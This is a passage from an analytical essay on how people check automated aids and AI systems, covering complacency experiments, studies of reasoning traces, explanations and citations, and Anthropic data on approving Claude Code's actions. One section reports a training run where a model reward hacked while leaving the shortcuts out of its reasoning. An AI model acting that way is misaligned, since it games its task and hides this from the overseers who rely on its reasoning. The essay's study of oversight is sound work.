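Manzey and colleagues conclude that both loops influenced how much people checked. Their data support this for the aid's failures but not for its successes. If success reduced checking, more people should have followed the wrong diagnosis after 20 correct ones than after five. Among participants who had not experienced an early failure, half as many followed it after 20 as after five, though the numbers are too small for the difference to mean much.

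The absence of a decline in checking is weak evidence against the success loop in ordinary work. These students were clearly instructed to check, could do it in a few clicks, and worked with the aid for about two hours at most. Manzey and colleagues acknowledge that such effects usually develop over months or years outside the laboratory. An experiment that gave people so little time to tire of checking could easily miss them.

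The effect of having seen a failure is better supported. Nine of the 44 people without an early failure followed the wrong diagnosis at the end, compared with two of the 44 who had seen one. That difference is statistically significant, but it would not have been if one person in each condition had decided differently, making it eight against three. The stronger evidence is that, in three Berlin experiments, people who had seen the aid fail in a particular way checked more thoroughly for that kind of failure. The practice of planting errors to keep people alert is based on this effect.

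### Looking without noticing

In the first experiment, the last block with the aid ended with one more fault, and this time the aid misdiagnosed it. Eighteen of the 42 people with an aid followed the wrong diagnosis. Thirteen of the 14 people working without an aid got it right, so the fault was not especially hard to identify. People with an aid probably did worse on it than they would have alone.

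Yet 11 of the 18 had opened every reading needed to tell that the diagnosis was wrong. People who followed the wrong diagnosis did not reliably differ from those who rejected it in how many of the necessary readings they opened.

People who caught the error slowed down when the readings contradicted the diagnosis, while people who missed it spent about as long on each reading as they had when the aid was right. The two groups had not differed during the earlier blocks, so a supervisor could not have predicted from people's speed who would miss the error.

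Someone who opens the evidence and still follows the aid might understand that the readings contradict the diagnosis but trust the aid more, or might look at the readings without taking them in. To find out which, Manzey and colleagues stopped the second experiment as soon as each participant had accepted or rejected the final diagnosis, and asked them what they had just seen.

Eleven people had accepted the aid's diagnosis. Six of them had not opened all the readings needed to check it. The other five had, but only one of them could report the contradictory evidence correctly, and he gave no clear reason for ignoring it. Three said that the nitrogen flow had been at its standard level, as the diagnosis implied, although the reading they had opened was much lower. The last could not recall how two of the readings compared. Only four of the 77 people who had rejected the diagnosis had trouble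 recalling what they had checked.

Manzey and colleagues call this "looking but not seeing" and compare it to *inattentional blindness*, in which people fail to notice something they are looking at. They think it unlikely that the students misinterpreted the readings to fit the diagnosis, because they were well trained and the contradiction was plain. I think their evidence leaves that possibility open.

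Someone who expects a standard flow may misread a low one or misremember it a moment later. Either way, they had no real chance of catching the error by checking.

Manzey and colleagues cite a similar finding from a simulator study by Sarter and colleagues, in which professional pilots looked at the display showing their flight management system's mode but still made errors about the mode.

If the analyst's firm audited her work by logging whether she opened the spreadsheet behind each summary, the 11 people who opened everything and still followed the wrong diagnosis would have passed the same kind of audit. In the first experiment, people with an aid normally opened more than 90 percent of the necessary readings, but only 24 of 42 rejected the one wrong diagnosis, a catch rate of 57 percent.

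It is hard to say how often people look without noticing the error. In the 2008 experiment by Bahner and colleagues, about 20 percent of those who followed the false diagnosis had opened everything needed to check it, compared with 61 percent and 45 percent in the two later experiments. The share of people who followed a wrong diagnosis ranged from 12.5 percent to 74 percent, even though all the participants were engineering students using versions of the same simulation. None of these percentages is a reliable estimate for office work.

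### Early and late errors

Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025), in *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, tested whether the timing of an AI's error changes how much people trust it. They asked 364 people to imagine being either military operators looking for security risks or social media moderators protecting children. Each person saw 14 images with labels from a simulated classifier. In most conditions, the classifier wrongly flagged one harmless image as dangerous. The misclassified image came first, last or at a random position, and the mistake was either severe or minor. In the remaining conditions, the classifier made no mistakes.

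After the last image, people rated their trust on a five-point scale. Trust was lowest, at 2.72, when a severe error came last, compared with 3.35 when a minor error came last. Averaged over both levels of severity, trust was nearly the same whether the error came at the beginning (3.11) or the end (3.01). Individual conditions differed significantly only in the military role. When Freel and colleagues left out the people who had seen no error, the combined effect of timing and severity was no longer statistically significant.

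These ratings would also result if every error reduced trust equally and trust then recovered, so they do not show that late errors do more lasting damage. Participants rated their trust only once, after the last image. Those who saw the error first had 13 correct labels in which to regain trust, while those who saw it last had none. Some participants' comments fit this explanation. One who saw an error on the first image wrote that the classifier "went from bad AI tool to surprisingly really good AI tool". Another who saw an early error concluded instead that such a system should "always be checked by humans for error".

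Freel and colleagues did not measure whether people checked later labels, and the Berlin results give reason not to infer this from the trust ratings. In Berlin, trust recovered after an early failure but the extra checking continued, so users who seem to trust a system again may still be checking because of an early mistake. If this holds for AI assistants, a product demonstration that hides early mistakes could reduce later checking more than trust ratings would suggest. Freel and colleagues raise a related concern about designers who arrange a system's outputs so that a session ends well.

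The difficulty of the task where an error occurs probably matters too. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) cites work by Papenmeier and colleagues, who found that people judged a predictive model less accurate when its errors fell on tasks described as easy. Raux and Dreyfuss found a similar effect. One explanation is that a mistake on an easy task is more surprising and makes people less sure what else the system might get wrong. It is reasonable to infer from a person's easy mistake that their harder work may also be wrong, because people who can do the hard parts of a job can usually do the easy ones. That inference is less reliable for a language model, which may fail at simple tasks and succeed at difficult ones.

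### From trained operators to users of language models

The Berlin participants were students, but there is evidence that professionals have similar problems. Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, concludes that complacency occurs in both novices and experts and that simple practice does not overcome it. Manzey and colleagues describe an experiment by Sarter and Schroeder in which pilots used an aid for dealing with ice on the aircraft. These pilots made better decisions than pilots without an aid when its advice was right, but worse ones when it was wrong, mainly because they followed the advice even though the motion of the aircraft contradicted it. An analyst with expertise in accounting may therefore still miss a wrong total.

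The effect of competing tasks should also carry over to language models. Most people who use a language model at work do so alongside other tasks, often to save time, so they are closer to Parasuraman's participants, who had to steer and manage fuel as well as monitor, than to people whose only job was to monitor.

Language model users may not check as thoroughly as the Berlin students did. The students had spent hours learning which readings to open for each fault, and could open them in a few seconds. Someone who asks a chatbot to summarise a contract may not know which clauses the summary could have got wrong, and finding out could take longer than reading the contract. Effort had a small effect in Berlin, where people skipped only a few steps of the hardest checks, but the effect could be much larger when a check takes half an hour.

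The failure loop may be weaker as well. A wrong repair order left a red light on, so the operator soon learned that the diagnosis had been wrong, but a user may never notice a wrong sentence in a report. Without feedback, the students in Jones and colleagues' experiment could not tell a consistently right model from a consistently wrong one, and a user in that position would experience many of the model's failures as successes. One failure may outweigh 20 successes, but only if the user notices it. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026), a paper on repeated interaction with AI, cites Lu and Yin's finding that people with little feedback use rules of thumb that can lead them to rely on an AI too little as well as too much.

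A language model's functions are also less clearly separated than the Berlin aid's. Operators could easily tell a missed alarm from a false diagnosis and adjust to each. A user who catches a chatbot inventing a reference might start checking references, all factual claims, or everything it writes. The Berlin results suggest the user would check only references, but the participants in those experiments had learned how each part of the system worked. Someone who thinks of the chatbot as a single author might react more broadly, as the operators in Muir and Moray's experiment did.

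The largest gap in this evidence is how long the effect lasts. Seeing an aid fail can increase checking for at least the rest of a two-hour session, but the experiments don't show whether the increase lasts beyond that, or whether months of correct outputs would eventually eliminate it. In the second Berlin experiment, only two people followed the final wrong diagnosis after having seen an earlier one, and both were in the group that received 20 correct diagnoses in between. Two people are far too few to show that the effect fades, but the question matters in practice because an analyst who catches one error will read many correct summaries over the following months.

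## Experiments on reading an AI's reasoning and opening its sources

The students in Berlin checked the aid's diagnoses against readings from the life-support system, which the aid did not produce. People often check a language model's answers using material the model itself supplies, such as a reasoning trace, an explanation or links to web pages. Reading this material is usually quicker than finding the answer independently. The analyst could read the assistant's steps in half a minute, while adding up the column herself takes five minutes.

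Reading an AI's reasoning could replace checking its answer if it raised trust only when the answer was right. To test this, experimenters have to show people both right and wrong answers and compare how often they accept each. Suppose people who see only the answers accept 60 percent of the right ones and 50 percent of the wrong ones. An explanation that raises both figures by ten points is persuasive, but it doesn't help people tell right answers from wrong ones. It helps with that only if it widens the gap between the two acceptance rates.

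### Finding planted flaws in a model's reasoning

In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) tested whether people notice flaws in a model's reasoning. They used 400 scenarios, each with a picture and a short description of a social situation. A model wrote step-by-step reasoning that ended in a verdict on whether the behaviour was morally acceptable. After confirming that the reasoning was sound, the researchers planted a single flaw in some of it. They deleted a sentence that the verdict depended on and smoothed over the gap (an omission), rewrote a sentence to contradict an earlier one (a contradiction), or inserted a plausible detail found in neither the picture nor the description (a hallucination).

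Each of 800 online workers then saw one piece of reasoning and said whether it contained a factual or logical error, how far they agreed with the verdict, and whether they would trust the system to make similar judgments.

| The reasoning people saw | Reported an error | Average trust (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5 percent | 3.23 |
| With an omission | 39.4 percent | 2.86 |
| With a contradiction | 69.0 percent | 2.33 |
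| With a hallucination | 66.3 percent | 2.22 |

Trust was lowest for the kinds of flaw that people noticed most. Among people who saw flawed reasoning, those who reported an error gave an average trust rating of 1.99, while those who missed it gave 3.12, close to the rating for sound reasoning. Flawed reasoning therefore lowered trust mainly when people noticed the flaw.

The detection figures are somewhat inflated, because 15.5 percent of people reported an error in reasoning that had none. If people who saw flawed reasoning were equally prone to false alarms, only about 28 percent of them really noticed an omission, compared with 63 percent for a contradiction and 60 percent for a hallucination. An analyst who notices 28 percent of omissions could find none in fifty reasoning traces and still be unable to rule out that a fifth of them contain one.

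Omissions are presumably hard to spot because they leave nothing on the page to notice. Park and colleagues suggest that some readers thought the missing step was too obvious to mention. If so, overlooking it was sometimes reasonable. But omissions were also the most common flaw they found in unaltered reasoning from six models. The analyst's assistant made this kind of error when it left out a branch's online orders. Its trace could have correctly listed every column it added without any reference to those orders.

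People reading a trace at work would probably catch fewer flaws than these participants did, because asking participants whether there was an error gave them a reason to look for one. Park and colleagues nonetheless treat the question as a measure of spontaneous scrutiny.

### When the verdict matters more than the reasoning

Half the verdicts in the experiment matched the scenarios' labels in the source dataset, and half were the opposite. When the reasoning was sound, average trust was 4.45 for matching verdicts and 1.97 for opposite ones. When the reasoning contained a hallucination, average trust was still 3.02 for matching verdicts. People therefore placed more trust in flawed reasoning for a verdict they probably agreed with than in sound reasoning for one they probably rejected.

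Across all participants, agreement with the verdict and trust in the system had a correlation of 0.82, where 1 is a perfect positive correlation. Some of this is to be expected, because someone who disagrees with the only verdict they have seen has good reason not to want more verdicts from the same system. People also rated agreement and trust one after the other on the same seven-point scale, which tends to make answers more alike.

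Park and colleagues conclude that users often overlook flawed reasoning when they agree with its verdict, but their figures only partly support this. When the verdict matched the label, 4 percent of people reported an error in sound reasoning and 55 percent reported one in reasoning with a contradiction. When it didn't match, the figures were 27 and 82 percent. A contradiction raised reports by about the same amount in both cases, 51 and 55 points. An omission raised them by 27 points when the verdict matched and 21 points when it didn't.

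Disagreement made people more likely to report an error whether the reasoning was sound or flawed, but not clearly better at telling the two apart. Their suspicion had some basis, since reasoning that leads to a wrong verdict probably contains an error. If the analyst reads a trace more critically whenever a total surprises her, she may doubt more totals without finding more of the mistakes.

The wording of the reasoning also affected how often people reported errors. Park and colleagues made some of the reasoning sound confident, with phrases such as "without doubt", and some sound hedged, with words such as "might". People reported errors in 40.5 percent of confident reasoning, 47 percent of neutral reasoning and 50.4 percent of hedged reasoning. These figures include sound reasoning, so the lower rate for confident reasoning may come partly from fewer false alarms. But the effect was strongest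 for omissions, which suggests that people also missed more real flaws.

Average trust was 2.70 for both confident and neutral reasoning. If confident wording makes people read less critically, it can do so without first raising their trust, so a company that tracked only users' trust ratings would not notice the change.

### Do explanations help people judge the answer?

Everyone in that experiment saw some reasoning, so it can't show whether seeing reasoning makes people trust an answer more. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, included a group who saw only the answer. They recruited high school graduates online, expecting them to be able to follow an explanation but not solve the problems themselves. Each participant got eight maths, physics and chemistry problems from a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam. The model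 DeepSeek R1 had answered four of each person's problems correctly and four incorrectly. Participants judged whether each answer was right and earned 25 cents for each correct judgment.

There were five groups of 25 people. One saw only the answer, one also saw R1's full reasoning trace, and one saw a summary of the trace. The fourth saw an explanation giving only reasons why the answer was right, and the fifth saw reasons for and against it.

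| What people saw with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4 percent | 54.2 percent | 6.2 points |
| Full reasoning trace | 75.0 percent | 54.0 percent | 21.0 points |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0 percent | 51.0 percent | 15.0 points |
| Reasons for | 74.0 percent | 58.0 percent | 16.0 points |
| Reasons for and against | 67.7 percent | 46.9 percent | 20.8 points |

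People who saw the full trace accepted about 15 points more of the right answers and no more of the wrong ones. The trace widened the gap between acceptance of right and wrong answers as much as reasons for and against did. These results do not support what the paper's abstract says about traces. The abstract calls traces and one-sided explanations "persuasive but not informative" and says they lead people to accept more answers whether or not the answers are right. It also says that only reasons for and against help people tell the difference. The abstract's description fits the one-sided explanation better, because it raised acceptance of wrong answers by about 4 points, but it raised acceptance of right answers by about 14.

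Palod and colleagues also report "false trust", which they define as the share of accepted answers that were wrong. Despite its name, this measures reliance. It was highest, at 47.3 percent, for people who saw only the answer, and lower with every kind of explanation. They attribute the high figure to participants' limited knowledge of the subjects. But they assigned people to groups at random, so limited knowledge should have affected every group about equally.

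All these differences are uncertain. Each acceptance figure rests on about 100 judgments by 25 people, and Palod and colleagues report no significance tests. The apparent benefit of reasons for and against was a fall from 54.2 to 46.9 percent in wrong answers accepted. That is a difference of about seven judgments and could easily be chance. The trace's 15-point gain in right answers accepted is slightly harder to attribute to chance. The experiment provides no evidence that traces make people accept more wrong answers, but it is too small to rule that out.

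If the figures are roughly right, the choice between showing a trace and showing reasons for and against depends on which mistakes do more harm. People who saw reasons for and against accepted about 7 points fewer wrong answers than people who saw the trace, but also about 7 points fewer right ones. Half the answers here were wrong, so the reasons are the better choice if accepting a wrong answer does more harm than rejecting a right one. If the model were right 19 times out of 20 and people reacted the same way, the reasons would be better only if accepting a wrong answer did about 20 times as much harm as rejecting a right one.

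An example from the paper illustrates how reasons against an answer might help. R1 had solved an integral correctly, and a second model had to argue that the answer might be wrong. The second model mostly listed mistakes that someone could make, such as forgetting to halve a result, without showing that R1 had made any of them. Noticing that these objections are hypothetical gives a reader some evidence that the answer is sound, but a reader who doesn't notice may reject it.

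The trace's effect also varied with people's own knowledge. Among those who said they couldn't solve a problem, 46.7 percent of judgments were correct with the answer alone and 58.9 percent with the trace. Among those who said they knew the answer immediately, 80 percent were correct with the answer alone and 63.6 percent with the trace. Few responses came from people who said they knew the answer, so this is only weak evidence that a trace can distract someone who can check the answer directly. If so, the analyst, who can add up a column, may have less to gain from reading the assistant's steps than a manager who can't.

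### Explanations for right and wrong answers

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, ran a larger experiment on explanations and sources. They gave 308 people eight yes-or-no factual questions each, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. Each question came with a response from Theta, an AI system the researchers had invented. Half of Theta's answers were wrong, and participants never learned which. Each response contained either the answer alone or the answer with an explanation, three source links, or both.

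| What Theta's response included | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2 percent | 78.2 percent |
| Explanation | 78.2 percent | 82.8 percent |
| Sources | 73.4 percent | 68.2 percent |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9 percent | 76.9 percent |

Kim and colleagues deliberately chose questions that most people get wrong, so people who saw only the answer accepted more wrong answers than right ones. Adding an explanation raised acceptance of right answers by 11 points and of wrong answers by about 5. One-sided explanations had a similar effect in Palod and colleagues' experiment, raising acceptance of both right and wrong answers. In both experiments, the increase was larger for right answers, but the difference could have been due to chance.

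Of the 12 explanations for wrong answers, three contradicted themselves. For the question about Brazil, the AI answered yes, but its explanation put Brazil's population at 213 million, about half of the 430 million it gave for South America. People accepted 69.7 percent of the wrong answers with self-contradictory explanations, compared with 83.3 percent of those with consistent ones. The contradictions may have helped people reject wrong answers, but they occurred in only three questions, which may have differed in other ways.

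Even so, about seven in ten people in Kim and colleagues' experiment accepted an answer when its explanation contained evidence against it. In Park and colleagues' experiment, about the same proportion reported an error when the reasoning contained a contradiction. These results are consistent with people finding far fewer contradictions when nobody asks them to look. But the tasks were very different, and some of Kim and colleagues' participants may have seen the contradiction and accepted the answer anyway.

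The explanations were also of limited value partly because of how Kim and colleagues produced them. The researchers asked ChatGPT why the right answer to each question was right, and then why the wrong answer was right. It produced a plausible paragraph either way. When a model can justify both answers, a justification is little evidence for either, and readers have to judge whether its content is sound.

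### What a reasoning trace can leave out

The analyst can use a trace in two ways. She can check it as a worked solution, and if every step of the calculation holds, the total is right, however the assistant actually reached it. She can also read the trace to learn how the assistant works, and so whether to trust it with next month's spreadsheets. For that purpose, the trace has to be *faithful*, meaning that it includes whatever determined the answer.

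Readers can't easily tell whether an explanation is a record of the AI's reasoning process. Palod and colleagues asked participants whether the material they saw had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. Participants said yes for 83 percent of the one-sided explanations, but for only 56.5 percent of R1's full traces. Yet the one-sided explanations weren't a record of R1's process. A different model, DeepSeek V3, wrote them afterwards with instructions to explain why the answer was correct.

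Kim and colleagues found the same belief in an earlier study, in which 16 people thought aloud while using ChatGPT. Many of them, especially those who knew little about language models, believed its explanations described, at least roughly, how it had reached its answers. Three participants with technical knowledge firmly rejected this, and one of them described ChatGPT as "trained to provide answers that look like an explanation".

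Users of commercial products often don't see a model's reasoning trace. According to Palod and colleagues, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show summaries instead. A summary can omit a step from the trace, and a user who sees only the summary can't tell.

Training can also teach a model to leave things out. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a case involving *reward hacking*, in which a model gets a high score in training through a shortcut that defeats the purpose of the task. For example, a model asked to write a working program might write one that only passes the tests. Google analysed a small training run, not part of any production model, in which the model's written reasoning affected its reward.

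During that run, the model mentioned hacking 61 percent less in its reasoning, while signs of hacking in its solutions became 26 percent more common. The share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. In a comparable run where the training process no longer had access to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. Google takes this as evidence that the pressure on the written reasoning caused the omissions.

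Someone who judged the model only by its traces would have seen far fewer mentions of shortcuts as training went on, and could reasonably have come to trust the model more while it was taking more shortcuts. Even a perfectly careful reader could have caught at most 89 percent of the shortcuts from the traces at the start of training and 64 percent at the end. The traces were still useful because the model continued to mention most of its shortcuts, but a trace that mentioned none had become weaker evidence that the model had taken none.

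One small run can't show how often this happens in the models people use. In a related result, Cheng reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro, a released model, scores higher than all other current models on a test of how well a model can control what it writes in its reasoning. This doesn't show that a model able to keep something out of its reasoning does so in ordinary use.

An outcome check avoids the problem. If the analyst adds up the column herself, she will find a wrong total even if the trace omits the shortcut that caused it.

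### Links that few people open

A link to an outside source lets the user make an outcome check if the source is reliable and the user opens it. Just seeing a link might also raise trust. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025), Ding, Facciani and colleagues report an experiment on how seeing links and opening them affect trust. They drew on the philosopher Annette Baier's view that to trust someone is, in part, to stop monitoring them. They expected people to trust an answer more when they could check it, and less when they did.

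The 303 participants each typed in ten questions of their own and rated their trust in ChatGPT's answers from 1 to 10. Some saw answers without citations, and others saw answers with one or five citations, shown as numbers in square brackets. Some participants' citations pointed to web pages that Google had returned in a search for the answer, while others' were taken at random from answers to other people's questions. Participants could see a citation's web address by hovering over its number.

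People trusted answers with citations more than answers without them, but five citations raised trust no more than one did. Random citations also raised trust, though less than relevant ones. These results are less certain than the statistical tests suggest, because the tests treat about 3,000 ratings from about 300 people as independent.

People rarely looked at the addresses, moving the mouse over a citation in only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had any (about 10 percent). When they did look, they tended to rate the answer as less trustworthy. Answers with random citations that people had looked at averaged 7.55, compared with 7.73 for answers with no citations, which is not a significant difference. Random citations therefore seem to have raised trust only when people didn't look at them.

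That conclusion is uncertain because people chose which citations to look at. Someone who already doubted an answer was probably more likely to move the mouse over its citation, and would have rated the answer low anyway. Looking was also a very limited check, because people saw only a web address. They might be able to tell from it that a citation was irrelevant, but they couldn't tell whether the page supported the answer.

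It can be reasonable to trust a claim more because it has a citation. Any reader can look up a human author's source, and an author caught misusing sources loses credibility, so the citation is some evidence that the author was careful. That penalty doesn't apply to software that attaches links automatically, and if readers look at one citation in ten, most bad links will go unnoticed. Even the relevant citations in this experiment were pages found by a search after ChatGPT had answered, so they could not have been the basis for its answer.

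### Seeing a source and opening it

Kim and colleagues' experiment used real, mostly accurate sources, and these had a better effect. When answers came without an explanation, adding sources raised acceptance of right answers by about 6 points and lowered acceptance of wrong ones by 10.

But people clicked on a source in only about a quarter of the cases where they could, and 189 of the 308 never clicked on one. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source answered correctly 37 percent of the time, compared with 24.2 percent for those who saw sources but opened none and 19.5 percent for those who had no sources. Those who opened sources may have been more careful to begin with, so the difference between 37 and 24.2 percent probably exaggerates the benefit of opening them.

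So when Theta was wrong, most people who opened a source still gave the wrong answer. The sources might not have covered the exact point, or some participants may have looked at the right information without noticing it, as some of the Berlin students did. People also spent longer on a question when they opened a source, averaging 2.11 minutes, compared with 1.08 minutes when they had sources but didn't open any.

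Sources raised people's confidence even though few people opened them. With sources, people's confidence in their own final answer rose from 4.55 to 5.50 on a seven-point scale when Theta was right, and from 4.92 to 5.43 when it was wrong. In their comments, several participants described an answer with sources as more credible, and one called the absence of links "a red flag". If the analyst's assistant linked each total to the cell it came from, she might feel that she had verified a total when she had seen the link but not opened it.

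People do open evidence when it is easy to reach. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 people to decide, for each of eight factual claims, whether to use an AI system's verdict or do more research. Two documents that the system had used for each claim were one click away in the same window. About 64 percent of participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three people never opened any.

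One likely reason for the higher rate of checking is that the evidence was easy to reach, which made checking easy. The task also encouraged checking by asking people to decide whether the AI's verdict was good enough to use and giving them up to five minutes per claim. The experiment can't separate these influences, but it does show that people who use AI don't always check as rarely as they did in the other two experiments.

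### Explanations in place of evidence

Warren and colleagues also varied what people saw alongside the verdict. One group saw an explanation of the verdict, another saw an explanation of why the system was more or less certain, and a third saw only the verdict and a certainty score. In the group without an explanation, 83 percent opened all the evidence, compared with 55 and 57 percent in the other two groups. People were randomly assigned to these groups, so the explanations very probably led them to make fewer outcome checks.

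This reduction in checking did not clearly lead to more errors. People used 35.5 percent of the system's wrong verdicts when they had no explanation, 39.5 percent when they had an explanation of the verdict and 32.1 percent when they had an explanation of the system's certainty. The differences were not significant. The explanations quoted or summarised parts of the evidence, so some readers may have found what they needed there and been right to skip the documents. However, with about 70 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest increase in errors.

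Kim and colleagues asked people whether they wanted to ask Theta a follow-up question. When Theta gave only a correct answer, 71.4 percent wrote one, compared with 28.2 percent when it also gave an explanation. When the answer was wrong, and people still needed to ask more, an explanation lowered the share by nearly as much, from 65.3 to 27.6 percent.

Sources also reduced follow-up questions, but less for wrong answers. With sources alone, 47.1 percent of people wrote a question when the answer was wrong and 34.4 percent when it was right. Theta never replied to these questions, so they show only that people intended to check.

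Neither experiment shows that trust caused people to look further less often. Warren and colleagues found that people who trusted the system more reported basing their decisions on the evidence less often (r = −0.29), but differences in trust accounted for only about 8 percent of the variation in how often people reported using the evidence. Participants also rated their trust after the task, so trust could have affected their use of the evidence or the reverse. One participant wrote, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". Another described losing trust after finding that a verdict contradicted the evidence.

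An explanation can also make people doubt an answer if it discloses what is wrong with it. Łajewska and Balog (2026), in *Trust Me on This*, showed 21 online workers pairs of answers to the same question, one of them deliberately worse. In some pairs, the worse answer covered only one aspect of the topic or had no traceable source. The workers chose which answer they trusted more, then read truthful notes on each answer's sources or coverage and chose again. They preferred the better answer in 84 of 300 comparisons before reading the notes and in 165 afterwards.

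The improvement is large, but six of the workers made 180 of the 300 comparisons, and everyone saw the notes second, which may have made them think they should change their minds. Although the notes made it fairly clear which answer was worse, people still did not prefer the better one in 135 comparisons. Some found the worse answer clearer or more practical. Łajewska and Balog could also write accurate notes because they had created the weaknesses themselves. A deployed system would have to detect its own omissions, which are the kind of flaw that people find hardest to see in its reasoning.

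### Whether inspection changes later checking

These experiments measured what people thought or did while viewing the AI's reasoning or sources, or shortly afterwards. Park and colleagues' participants each saw a single item. Participants in the Palod, Kim and Warren experiments saw eight each, in sessions that typically lasted half an hour or less. None followed the same users over the following weeks, so they don't show whether an analyst who had read fifty sound traces would stop opening spreadsheets. Łajewska and Balog call for research on how explanations affect trust over time.

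Reading fifty sound traces could persuade the analyst that the assistant's method is reliable, so that she stops checking totals. Reading traces could also teach her where the assistant tends to go wrong, so that she checks fewer totals but chooses them better. She would open fewer spreadsheets in both cases, so only the share of errors she catches would distinguish them.

Some existing data could provide a first test. Ding and colleagues recorded which citations each person looked at over ten answers in a row. Their records could show whether people who found relevant citations early looked at fewer later, and whether people who found random ones became more suspicious of later answers. Such carry-over might partly explain why people trusted answers with random citations less than answers with relevant ones, although the two looked identical unless someone moved the mouse over a citation,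 which people did for only about one answer in ten. Warren and colleagues' records of which documents people opened could support a similar analysis. Both studies used short sessions, though, so like the Berlin experiments they could miss a decline that takes months.

A better test would randomly assign people to two groups. One group would read a model's early answers along with the reasoning behind them, all of it sound, while the other would read the same answers without the reasoning. Later, some of the answers would be wrong, and both groups would be able to spend extra time opening independent evidence. If the group that had read the reasoning opened less evidence and caught fewer errors, reading the reasoning would be the likely cause. Comparing people who choose to read the reasoning with people who don't would be less useful, because the readers may be more careful in general.

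The same test would be valuable for AI agents, which may show users a plan before acting. Reading a plan probably has the same main weakness as reading a trace, which is that missing steps are hard to notice. If the assistant's plan for updating the company's workbook doesn't include making a backup, the analyst has to think of the backup herself. Unlike the answers in these experiments, a plan also comes before there is any result to check, and the agent may do something else after she approves it.

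## Records of how people supervise AI agents at work

A user who has approved an AI agent's plan may still have to approve its individual actions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how this works in Claude Code, the company's agent for writing and running software. By default, the agent can read and search files freely, but it shows the user an approval prompt before it runs a command or changes a file. The user can allow the action, refuse it, or permit similar actions in future. Users can also turn off all the prompts, so that every action is approved automatically.

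The software records these choices, so AI companies can see how people supervise agents over months of real work instead of a few hours in a laboratory. But nobody assigned these users to different conditions, and the records rarely show which of the agent's actions were mistakes.

An approval prompt is a limited form of verification even for someone who reads every one. Like a plan, it comes before there is any result to check, and it usually shows a command but not what the command will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports about agents and users' files. In 31 of them, the prompt gave the user too little information to make an informed decision, and in 80, the agent's actions were approved automatically. Approving a script means allowing whatever it contains, so if the analyst's assistant asks to run one that updates the sales workbook, she has to open it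 to find out whether it will overwrite last month's figures.

### More automatic approval and more interruptions

In February 2026, the company published Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which compares Claude Code users with different amounts of experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions used fully automatic approval in about 20 percent of them. Among people who had reached about 750 sessions, the figure was over 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more. People with about ten sessions stopped it in 5 percent of turns, and more experienced users stopped it in about 9 percent. (A turn is the stretch of work the agent does after each message from the user.)

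One reading is that people supervise the agent less as they get used to it. With automatic approval, a harmful action goes ahead unless the user is watching and stops the agent in time.

Anthropic favours a different reading, that experienced users supervise the agent just as actively but choose better when to intervene. Users who approve each action have little need to interrupt, because they can refuse the next one, while those who let the agent run have to step in when it goes wrong. More interruptions may therefore mean that they are watching. On this reading, the analyst would no longer approve each change to the workbook but would watch the totals and interrupt the assistant when one looked odd.

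The rise in interruptions is limited evidence of active monitoring, because only 32 percent of interruptions supplied missing technical context or a correction. In 17 percent, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In others, the user already had enough help or wanted to take the next step themselves. If these proportions are the same for new and experienced users, interruptions to correct or inform the agent rose from about 1.6 to 2.9 percent of turns.

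Experienced users may also have longer turns, which give them more opportunities to interrupt. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) reports that each message typically leads to about five actions by the agent for novices and about twelve for experts. That study rated people's expertise at the task, not how many sessions they had had. But if turns lengthen with experience in the same proportion, interruptions fell from about 1 to 0.75 per 100 actions, even though they rose per turn.

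Both figures are also averages over many users, so the people who approve everything automatically may not be the ones who interrupt. Some experienced users could be supervising very closely while others hardly look.

Less supervision could be justified if the agent had become more reliable, and Anthropic has some evidence of this from its own staff. Between August and December 2025, the agent's success rate on the staff's hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of times staff intervened per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Claude judged which tasks had succeeded, so the size of the improvement is uncertain, and Anthropic gives no similar comparison for outside users.

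### What a 97 percent approval rate means

In August 2026, Anthropic published more data in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, which was written to justify replacing most approval prompts with an automated check for users on most subscription plans. Users approved 97 percent of the prompts that asked them to allow an action, but they rejected 39 percent of the plans the agent presented. Anthropic concludes that many users click through action prompts by reflex.

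The 97 percent figure alone is poor evidence for that conclusion. It measures agreement, which is high whenever nearly every request deserves approval. If one request in 1,000 were dangerous, the rate could be 97 percent whether users caught all of the dangerous ones or none of them.

The contrast with plans is more informative, but it has several possible explanations. People may reject a safe plan because they want something different, and rejecting it is a normal way to ask for a revision, whereas an action prompt usually concerns a small step towards something the user has already asked for. Still, the 39 percent figure shows that users don't accept everything the agent proposes. If they approved actions only because they trusted the agent in general, they would presumably approve more of its plans too.

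Anthropic had earlier reported an approval rate of 93 percent. The rise to 97 percent is slightly surprising, because standing permissions remove many routine prompts, so a larger share of the remaining prompts should be doubtful. People may have become less careful, or the agent may have made fewer requests that deserved refusal. The two figures may also cover different groups of users.

Standing permissions had become common by June 2026. According to Anthropic, 49.5 percent of active users of the command-line version had written at least one rule allowing certain commands without a prompt, and that share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. Five percent allowed any command, and another 43 percent had rules that let the agent run any program in a language such as Python, which in practice allows almost anything. About 62 percent of users had at some point turned off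 the prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts off.

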